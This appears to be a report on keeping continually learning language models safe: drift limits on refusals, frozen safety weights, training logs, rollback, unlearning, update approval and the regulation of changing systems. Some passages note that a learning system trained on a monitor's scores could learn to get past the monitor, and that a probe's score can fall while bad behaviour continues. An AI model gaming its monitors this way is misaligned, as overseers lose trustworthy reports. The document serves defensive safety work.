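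But the KL divergence also rises when a model learns something it should. If the tested model names the old prime minister with 98 per cent probability and the updated model names the new one with the same probability, the divergence is about 3.7, more than 200 times the value for the weakened refusal. A developer therefore has to measure the divergence on questions whose answers should stay the same.

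Averaging can also hide a change in one kind of behavior. If ten of 1,000 prompts are harmful requests, a divergence of 0.017 on each of them adds just 0.00017 to the average, so each kind of behavior needs its own limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful advice made a model more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but the change would not have shown up in a single overall score because it was concentrated in particular kinds of behavior.

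A more direct method is a behavioral floor, a minimum score that every version must reach, such as refusing 93 per cent of a fixed set of harmful requests. A model that refuses everything would pass that test, so the developer also needs a floor for answering harmless requests that sound alarming. For this reason, *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for finding and repairing safety drift, warns against treating a high refusal rate as proof of safety.

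Setting a minimum for one safety measure does not protect the others. In SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues required the refusal rate to stay within 5 per cent of the original model's. Across 15 updates, the rate fell below this floor three times, triggering extra safety training. Even so, the broader safety score, which also covers truthfulness and bias, was 6.2 points lower after three updates than at the start.

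### Small losses that add up

A limit also needs the right point of comparison. Suppose the tested model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and each update lowers this by 0.2 percentage points. The developer rejects any version that loses more than 0.5 points compared with the previous one.

| Update | Refusal rate, % | Loss since the previous version | Loss since the tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
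| 1 | 94.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 92.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 72 | 80.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| 144 | 66.2 | 0.2 | 28.8 |

Every update passes, but after 30 days the model has lost 28.8 points. A minimum score of 93 per cent, two points below the tested model's, would have stopped the decline at the eleventh update.

Adding up the KL divergences of the individual updates would not reveal the problem either. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so the divergences of many small updates add up to much less than the divergence of the large change they produce together. In this example, the 144 divergences between successive versions add up to about 0.002, while the divergence between the tested model and the last version is 0.25.

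Some methods compare each model with its predecessor. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an approximate limit on forgetting at each stage, based on the KL divergence between consecutive models on old prompts. This is useful for designing an update, but it doesn't limit total forgetting over many stages. SafeAnchor sets its floor relative to the original model and its KL penalty relative to the previous version. Even with both protections, Llama-2 lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points in each of five updates. All five would have passed a limit of three points per update, though the total loss was 9.8 points.

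Real losses may also vary much more from one update to the next than those in the table. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals within five training steps. A limit on each update is still worth having because it can catch such a sudden drop immediately.

After a full evaluation, the developer may want to use the newly tested version as the new baseline. This makes sense for facts, which go out of date. For refusals, it would bring back the original problem more slowly, because allowing a two-point drop every month permits a loss of 24 points in a year.

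### Can safety stay in a part that never changes?

Drift limits detect a loss of safety behavior after training has caused it. If that behavior depended on a separate part of the network, the developer could freeze that part and train the rest freely.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues searched five open models from the Llama and Qwen families for a part of the weights that carries only safety. They compared each model's weights before and after its safety training and identified the main directions in which the weights had moved. Later updates along these directions were unusually effective both at improving the model's mathematics and at making it harmful, which suggests that the directions don't carry only safety.

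They then trained the models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, and removed the part of the update that lay along the safety directions. The models became less harmful, but their mathematics scores also fell. They found no linear subspace (set of directions) in the models' weights or internal activity that was specific to safety behavior.

Kim, Won and colleagues had more success in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026). They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on an ordinary task and froze different shares of the weights that mattered most for safety. The harm score averages results on plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

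| What they froze | Harm score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 |
| 10% of the weights | 34.0 |
| 30% of the weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of the weights | 18.4 |
| 10%, after rewriting the weights in new coordinates | 14.7 |

A two-weight example shows why new coordinates can help. Suppose refusals depend only on the sum w₁ + w₂, and the weights are 3 and 1. Freezing w₁ doesn't protect the sum, because training can still change w₂. But the developer can describe the same weights by their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, then freeze the sum and train the difference. If the difference becomes 6, the weights become 5 and −1, but refusals don't change because the sum is still 4. Kim and colleagues find suitable coordinates by recording the model's internal activity while it refuses harmful requests.

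Their method protects much of a model's safety through one round of fine-tuning, but protecting it through a long series of updates is harder. In SafeAnchor, the directions that mattered for safety shifted as the model learned. When Guo and colleagues didn't recalculate them after each update, the final safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. Strict protection also lowered performance on the new subjects by 4.4 points, which fits the finding that safety and other abilities overlap. A part that a developer freezes before release may therefore become the wrong one to freeze after enough updates, and freezing cannot replace the floors.

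### Linking each update to its data

When a model crosses a limit, the developer has to find out why. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that this is harder for a model that learns in use, because the cause may be its original training, its later learning or both.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a log precise enough to repeat a training run exactly. For each small batch of examples, the system writes a 32-byte record containing the random seed, the learning rate, the training step number and error-detecting codes. A separate list gives the identifiers of the examples in order, because changing the order would slightly change the weights. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the log of 20,256 batches took up 4.1 megabytes, while a single checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes.

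A log for a live stream would also need to record the source and arrival time of each article and, for each user reaction, the version of the model that the user saw. It should link every update to its test results and to whoever approved it. The developer could then list all the updates that used a particular website.

The developer has to start logging before training begins, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these details afterwards. The log records that an article was in the batch, but not what the model learned from it. The identifiers may contain personal data, so Abdullah X suggests replacing them with protected codes.

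### Checking the model's internal features

One way to check whether a model's mechanisms for refusing have survived an update is to follow the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany refusals. A common way to find it is to subtract the model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) compared the original direction r₀ with the later direction r_t by calculating

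cos θ = r₀·r_t/(‖r₀‖ ‖r_t‖)

which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if the two are at right angles. The direction moved in all three models tested during ordinary fine-tuning, and it moved most in the early stages.

This movement makes a check along the old direction unreliable. Suppose r₀ is (1, 0) and r_t is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. A harmful request that activates the new direction at full strength gives a reading of only 0.8 along the old one. If the alarm goes off below 0.9, the developer will think that refusals have weakened when only their direction has changed.

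An old check can also miss real damage. *RefusalGuard* considers the possibility that fine-tuning changes the shape of the region of internal activity that produces refusals. Requests might then still reach the region, but a small disturbance could push them out. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the score from a fixed probe for bad behavior can fall while the behavior continues. As one remedy, it tests refitting the probe to the current model's activity, using the original labelled examples.

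Refitting can show that the current model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but not that this distinction still causes it to refuse. The developer could check this by suppressing the refitted direction and seeing whether refusals stop. Current tools mostly describe a model at one moment, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that mature methods for following a feature through many updates do not exist yet. For now, developers can use internal checks only as a supplement to tests of behavior.

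### Three ways to undo a lesson

An update stored in external memory is the easiest kind to undo, because someone can delete the entry and any notes derived from it within minutes, without changing the model's weights.

If a system has stored what it learned from bad data in its weights, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before that data arrived and replay the clean data that followed. Abdullah X showed that this can remove the bad data's effect exactly. During the replay, the system replaces each deleted example with a blank that contributes nothing to the update, and keeps the order, random seeds and learning rates unchanged. All 2.8 billion weights were identical to those from a separate run that ignored the deleted examples.

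The cost depends mainly on when the earliest bad example arrived. These figures are for a model with 160 million weights:

| Deleted examples | Share of training steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, early in the run | 100% |
| 1%, in the middle | 80% |
| 1%, late | 41% |
| 5%, scattered at random | 100% |

If m bad examples are scattered at random through a training run, the developer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first bad example. That is half the run for one example and 95 per cent for 20. Abdullah X obtained exact results only on a single graphics processor with fixed software, whereas large models train on many processors at once. A developer repairing a live model could accept a nearly exact replay and then test the result.

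Replay works less well for a product that learns from users' reactions. If a bad update changed the model's answers, all the later reactions were to the changed answers. Removing the cause of the bad update doesn't fix this later data, because the rebuilt model would still be learning from reactions to a different version's answers. The developer may have to discard the data and collect more.

Unlearning is meant to avoid the replay by training the current model to forget particular material. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, November 2026) compared seven methods. In one test, a Llama-2 model trained on BBC news had to forget 889 articles and keep what it had learned from the others. The target was a model that had never trained on those articles. The researchers measured usefulness by how well the model answered questions about other BBC articles.

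With every method, the model had lost at least a third of its original usefulness by the time it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as the retrained model. The search for better results covered about 2,400 combinations of settings across all eight tests in the study.

The researchers' own method, PINT, did much better at forgetting the articles' wording. It trains the model so that its internal activity carries less information about the next word of the unwanted text, while its activity on other text stays close to the original model's. PINT matched the retrained model on word-for-word recall and kept 91 per cent of the original model's usefulness. Forgetting the wording helps with copyright, but for a false news report the claim matters more.

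PINT also made planted "poisons" undetectable while keeping 91 per cent of the model's usefulness, whereas the other methods kept at most 63 per cent. These poisons were random noise that Pawelczyk and Sebastian Bordt had added to training examples in an earlier study, so the result doesn't show that PINT could remove a planted story.

Unlearning can damage related knowledge too. In a test with fictitious people, an older method that removed a model's knowledge of their occupations also reduced its accuracy on their university subjects from 99 to 19 per cent, while PINT kept it at 97 per cent. Shkabrii and colleagues do not establish how PINT affects safety behavior, so a developer would have to repeat the safety tests after using it.

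### A bad source discovered nine days later

Suppose an assistant trains on 10,000 news articles every night from 02:00 to 04:00. On day 1 it starts training on articles from a website that a fraudster has taken over. The site supplies 40 articles a day, many of them claiming that a healthy bank is about to fail. On the morning of day 10, the assistant repeats the claim in its weekly test. By then it has trained on 100,000 articles since the last clean version, 400 of them from the fraudster's site.

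| Time | What the developer does | Newest news in the weights users get |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10, 09:00 | Confirms the alarm with new questions and stops further updates | Day 10, with the false claim |
| Day 10, 12:00 | Finds that the error began on day 1 and returns to the day 0 checkpoint | Day 0 |
| Day 10, 14:00 | Removes the bad articles and starts the replay | Day 0 |
| Day 11, 12:00 | Finishes ten old updates and the one it had postponed, 22 hours of training in all | Day 0 |
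| Day 14, 12:00 | Finishes a three-day evaluation and releases the rebuilt model | Day 11 |

To find when the error began, the developer asks stored versions of the model the questions about the bank. Testing the middle version of the remaining range each time takes at most four tests for ten versions. The developer then uses the log to find the sources of the articles about the bank in the day 1 update. The developer also has to search for copies on other sites, including any of the assistant's own answers that people have published.

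Returning to day 0 removes the false claim within three hours of the alarm, but it also removes what the assistant learned from 99,600 other articles, or 249 good articles for every bad one. For the next four days, its weights contain no news from after day 0. Retrieval can fill much of the gap if the developer also blocks the bad site from search, but it helps less with questions that depend on many connected events. OpenAI had an easier task when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, because it only had to restore the previous version, with no daily lessons to replay.

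The developer could instead train the current model on a correction, which might take only two hours and would keep what the model had learned from other news. But the model might also keep conclusions it had drawn from the false claim, as with the mistaken election result. A correction could still serve as a temporary repair if a full rollback would do more harm than the remaining errors.

All of this depends on having kept the right checkpoint. If the developer stored daily versions for only a week, the day 0 version would be gone, and the developer would have to choose between unlearning and returning to a much older release. The replay also takes longer if the error is found later. If the error had gone unnoticed for 60 days, repeating the updates would take about five days, during which more news would arrive.

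### Who approves an update

Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights. They recommended that every model made this way be evaluated for safety as well as performance, and that a person then confirm it before anyone uses it. According to The Rio Times, they say people can read these edits and undo them like tracked changes in software. An ordinary training update can't be read this way, so whoever approves it has to rely on the log and the test results.

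With a new version every five hours, someone would have to approve about five a day, and approval could easily become a formality. A more realistic rule would let updates through automatically if they stay within every limit, and require a named person's decision when an update crosses a limit, uses a new source or changes the reward. The same person could decide when to change the version used for comparison. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies may keep a freely learning model for internal use and give the public tested snapshots of it. Reviewers would then have fewer versions to approve and more time for each.

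Another model could do some of the checking. The essay describes a learning method that withholds an update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on. But a monitor that learns from the same stream may drift in the same direction as the model it checks. In the example of the bank, a monitor that had trained on the same 400 articles might find nothing wrong with the assistant's answer.

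The essay therefore favours keeping a trusted monitor's weights fixed and giving it as little access as possible to the learning system's memories. A fixed monitor will gradually go out of date and may flag true reports about events missing from its training data. The developer could update it less often than the learning system, from a small set of carefully checked sources, and test each version before using it. The learning system should not train on the monitor's scores, because it could learn to get past the monitor without behaving better.

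## What regulators require when a model changes

A company can decide for itself who approves an update, but some updates also need a new official assessment. The rules for these assessments mostly assume that a company finishes a product, has it checked and then sells it. The European Union's AI Act and the American rules for medical devices allow a product to keep changing, but only if its maker describes the changes in advance. That requirement suits a narrow system much better than an assistant that learns from the news.

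### When an updated system counts as a new one

The AI Act is strictest with high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before releasing one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) needs a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

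According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, a change to a released system is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer or other outside company that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft.

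Article 43(4) of the AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. No provider can know its system's future weights, so in practice it would have to declare how the system learns, from what data, and within what limits. Fixed limits, such as a minimum accuracy score, would also catch small losses that add up.

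It is still hard to tell which changes are substantial. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer regularly retrains its applicant-screening tool on the last twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one. Whether these changes are substantial depends partly on how broadly the provider described future changes at the start. The Commission plans guidelines on this, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and CERRE suggests that they list changes that count as substantial and changes that don't, as guidance on medical software already does.

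Under the EU's general guide to product rules, makers who must reassess a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This helps less when training changes all of a model's weights than when someone replaces one part of a machine, because the training may affect any of the model's abilities.

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE finds it unclear whether the exemption covers A/B tests on real users. A company like Cursor, which has to release each version to train the next, would probably struggle to describe its live training as research before release.

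### Later deadlines and older systems

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A high-risk system on the market by the relevant date does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The article and its recital do not make clear whether ordinary learning counts as a change of design. A provider could argue that the design includes the learning procedure, which has stayed the same, but a regulator could reply that the weights determine what the system does, and these have changed. This uncertainty gives companies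 a reason to release learning systems shortly before the relevant date.

### Feedback loops and monitoring

Article 15 of the AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. For example, a tool that ranks job applicants might learn from the performance of the people a company hired. If the company hired only applicants the tool ranked highly, the tool gets no data on whether it was wrong about the others.

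All providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. *Recital 155* calls this monitoring key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. It also says providers must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before providers' first deadline.

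### Approving the changes to a medical device in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes in it without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

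The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. As summarised in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker should describe the planned modifications, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The full guidance covers both changes that engineers make by hand and those the software makes automatically. A count of authorised plans would not show how many devices learn by themselves, since many plans may cover only occasional retraining by engineers.

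### A diagnostic camera that updates every month

Suppose a company sells a camera system that examines skin and flags possible melanomas. The company declares that it will retrain the system every month on new images taken with the same model of camera and paired with biopsy results. Every version must detect at least 90 per cent of melanomas, both overall and in each group of skin tones. The EU assessors and the FDA both accept the plan.

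| Month | What happens | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| March | The new version detects 94% of melanomas, and at least 90% in every group | Release it without a new assessment or application |
| April | The new version detects 93% overall but 86% among patients with dark skin | Keep the March version in use |
| May | The company wants to train on images from a different camera | Probably seek approval first, because the plan covers only one camera |
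| June | The company wants the system to recommend treatment | Obtain a new EU assessment and apply to the FDA again, because the purpose has changed |

The limits are clear, but checking them every month takes many patients. Suppose the true detection rate is 94 per cent and the company wants to show that it is above 90 per cent. With the significance level and power used above for safety tests, the number of confirmed melanomas it needs is

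n = (1.645 · √(0.90 · 0.10) + 0.842 · √(0.94 · 0.06))² / 0.04² ≈ 300

If one group accounts for a tenth of all melanomas, the company must collect about 3,000 melanomas to get 300 from that group. Few companies could do this in a month. Reusing one fixed set of test images would be easier, but the results would become less reliable with each version.

The company also has a feedback loop. Suppose 5,000 patients use the system in a month and 100 of them have melanoma. The system flags 500 patients, including 90 of the 100, and doctors biopsy only the patients it flags. The only melanomas in the new training data are then the 90 it caught, so it appears to have missed none. The same would happen if the next version missed 20, so the system could fall below its declared limit while every monthly report showed perfect detection.

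One remedy is for doctors to examine a random tenth of the 4,500 patients the system did not flag each month. On average they would find one of the ten missed melanomas, but in about 35 per cent of months they would find none (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The company would have to combine several months of these checks to estimate the true rate, so it might reasonably update less often than its plan allows.

Testing by skin tone may also require data that reveals ethnic origin, which EU law protects especially strictly. The EU's Omnibus lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias only when they have no other way to do so. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This rule is awkward for a system that retrains every month, because a bias corrected in March can return in April, after the provider has had to delete the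 data.

Even a permitted update can adversely affect other systems in a hospital. CERRE describes a system that estimates patients' risk before surgery and sends its scores to two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that sets off alarms on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and stays within the system's declared plan. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and nobody has tested the other two systems on them. The alarms may become less reliable even though their software has not changed.

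### An assistant that learns the news every night

A general assistant has no equivalent plan. Unless it has a high-risk purpose, it needs no conformity assessment. As CERRE points out, this means there is no assessed version to compare an update with. The concept of a substantial modification doesn't fit such an assistant well.

The EU AI Act places separate duties on the provider of the general-purpose model inside an assistant. As a rule of thumb under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

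Suppose the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, and another company trains the model every night on 10,000 news articles of 1,000 tokens each. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the company would reach the threshold after

(15 × 10¹² / 3) / 10⁷ = 500,000 nights

or almost 1,400 years, even if all its updates counted together. Yet ten harmful examples were enough to damage the internal patterns behind a Llama model's refusals. The threshold may be a fair way to identify companies that have in effect built a new model, but it is useless for detecting a gradual loss of safety. If the original developer carries out the updates, the guidelines treat them as part of the same model's life, so its existing duties continue and no new model arises.

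An employer that uses the assistant to sift CVs, however, can become a provider, because it is using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). The employer then needs an assessment of a system whose underlying model another company changes every night. It could try to describe those changes in advance, but it doesn't know what tomorrow's news will be or how the model will respond to it. The practical solution is to buy access to a frozen version. It is less clear whether the employer becomes a provider if personnel staff only ask the assistant to summarise CVs. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

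California's law on frontier models, SB 53, comes closer to covering gradual change. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. How well the law covers gradual learning therefore depends on each developer's criterion. A developer may never report anything if it compares each version only with the previous night's. It will eventually have to report if it compares each version with the last one it reported on.

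A better criterion could resemble the one in an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. That version called for a new assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold in areas relevant to risk, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Nightly news updates would not trigger the first condition, for the same reason they would not trigger the Commission's threshold. The second condition would cover them, but a model could go through about 180 updates before the assessment.

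### Do fixed rules fail?

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Georgetown University law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could undermine much of current AI regulation. He calls his predictions speculative because no general-purpose model yet learns this way. Both SB 53 and the AI Act use training compute to determine which models face the strictest rules. If a model can gain dangerous abilities from its users after release, its original training is a less reliable guide to what it can do. There may also be at least as many different models as users, and an audit done before release will soon be out of date for all of them.

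Continual learning would also complicate liability. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent who uses the product unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have had no way to notice the problem, and the original developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled the model. At present the same laboratories usually have both expertise and control, which makes them a natural target for regulation. Rules that govern a company's conduct instead of its models face a similar difficulty if the important changes happen after the company has finished its work.

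His argument is strongest when each user has separate weights. A developer that updates one central model from the news still chooses the sources, runs the training and knows which version is in use, so responsibility is much less diffuse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worries that a model which keeps learning will have no natural boundaries between versions, but a model updated nightly still has them.

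The AI Act's text supports a more optimistic view. It provides for systems that keep learning, through an exception, a duty to control feedback loops and a duty to monitor. The European Union's Omnibus includes "AI systems that learn from their environment" among the types of technology for which assessment bodies can seek approval. It also puts the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge of most assistants whose provider built the underlying model. The office can demand access to such a system, ask for explanations and order the company to keep its data and documents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary EU code for these models allows evaluations to be triggered by the passage of time or the amount of training, as well as by a new release.

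On this view, regulators need better guidance more than new laws. I think that is essentially right for the skin camera, because the company has a declared purpose, measurable limits and a duty to look for harm.

The duties on feedback loops and monitoring don't cover the news assistant, because they apply only to high-risk systems. If the assistant gradually refuses fewer requests, the change may not cause a reportable incident until long after it began.

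The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes replacing one-off approval with continuous certification, in which regulators could watch a model's behavior in real time. Wilf-Townsend also expects pressure for continuous monitoring, but warns that monitoring each user's copy of a model could threaten privacy. For a central model, regulators could start more simply by requiring a new evaluation after a fixed period or amount of learning, and comparing the results with those of the last fully tested version.

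### News articles and copyright

A developer also needs the right to use the stream. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these notices. A developer training offline can check them once for the whole dataset, but one training on a stream has to check them whenever it collects articles. If a newspaper opts out, the developer can stop collecting its articles at once, but the weights will still reflect the ones the model has already trained on.

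The directive allows companies to keep their copies only for as long as the mining requires. It is debatable whether this lets a developer store old articles and replay them for years to keep a model from forgetting.

Copyright protects a journalist's wording but not the facts, so an assistant may tell people who won an election. The dispute is about copying during training. American courts decide case by case whether such copying is fair use, partly by considering its effect on the market for the original. A publisher of fresh news may have a stronger case on that factor than the owner of an old archive, because people can get this morning's story from an assistant instead of visiting the newspaper's site.

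A licence avoids much of this uncertainty, but it should have separate terms for retrieval, training and storage for replay, and should cover what happens when it ends. The developer can stop retrieving a newspaper's articles the day the licence ends, but removing a year of them from the weights could mean repeating a year of updates from every other source.

### Video and the right to erasure

The Omnibus leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force alongside the AI Act. Footage of a recognisable person is personal data, so a company that trains on it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The GDPR's exemption for purely household activities is narrow. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed a public street, and a company collecting such footage for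 training has an even weaker claim to the exemption.

Some uses of video are illegal whatever the safeguards. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the untargeted scraping of CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. These bans took effect in February 2025. A robot may still learn how doors open, but the bans limit what its developer may do with the faces it records.

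People can also ask a company to erase their data, and it normally has one month to respond. Exceptions to this right include freedom of expression, which will often protect accurate news reports. A passer-by filmed by a home robot has a stronger claim than someone named in such a report. The company can delete the clip, any copies in its replay store and any notes about the person. Whether it must also change the model's weights depends on whether they still contain personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. The Commission and the board plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data-protection law apply together.

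If the duty does extend to the weights, complying will be expensive, because removing even a few scattered clips can mean repeating most of a training run. Every checkpoint saved after the model trained on the first of those clips is also affected, so the company may have to delete the versions it was keeping for a rollback. The AI Office could also order the company to preserve data for an investigation. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a company must keep by law, so the passer-by might then have to wait for the deletion.
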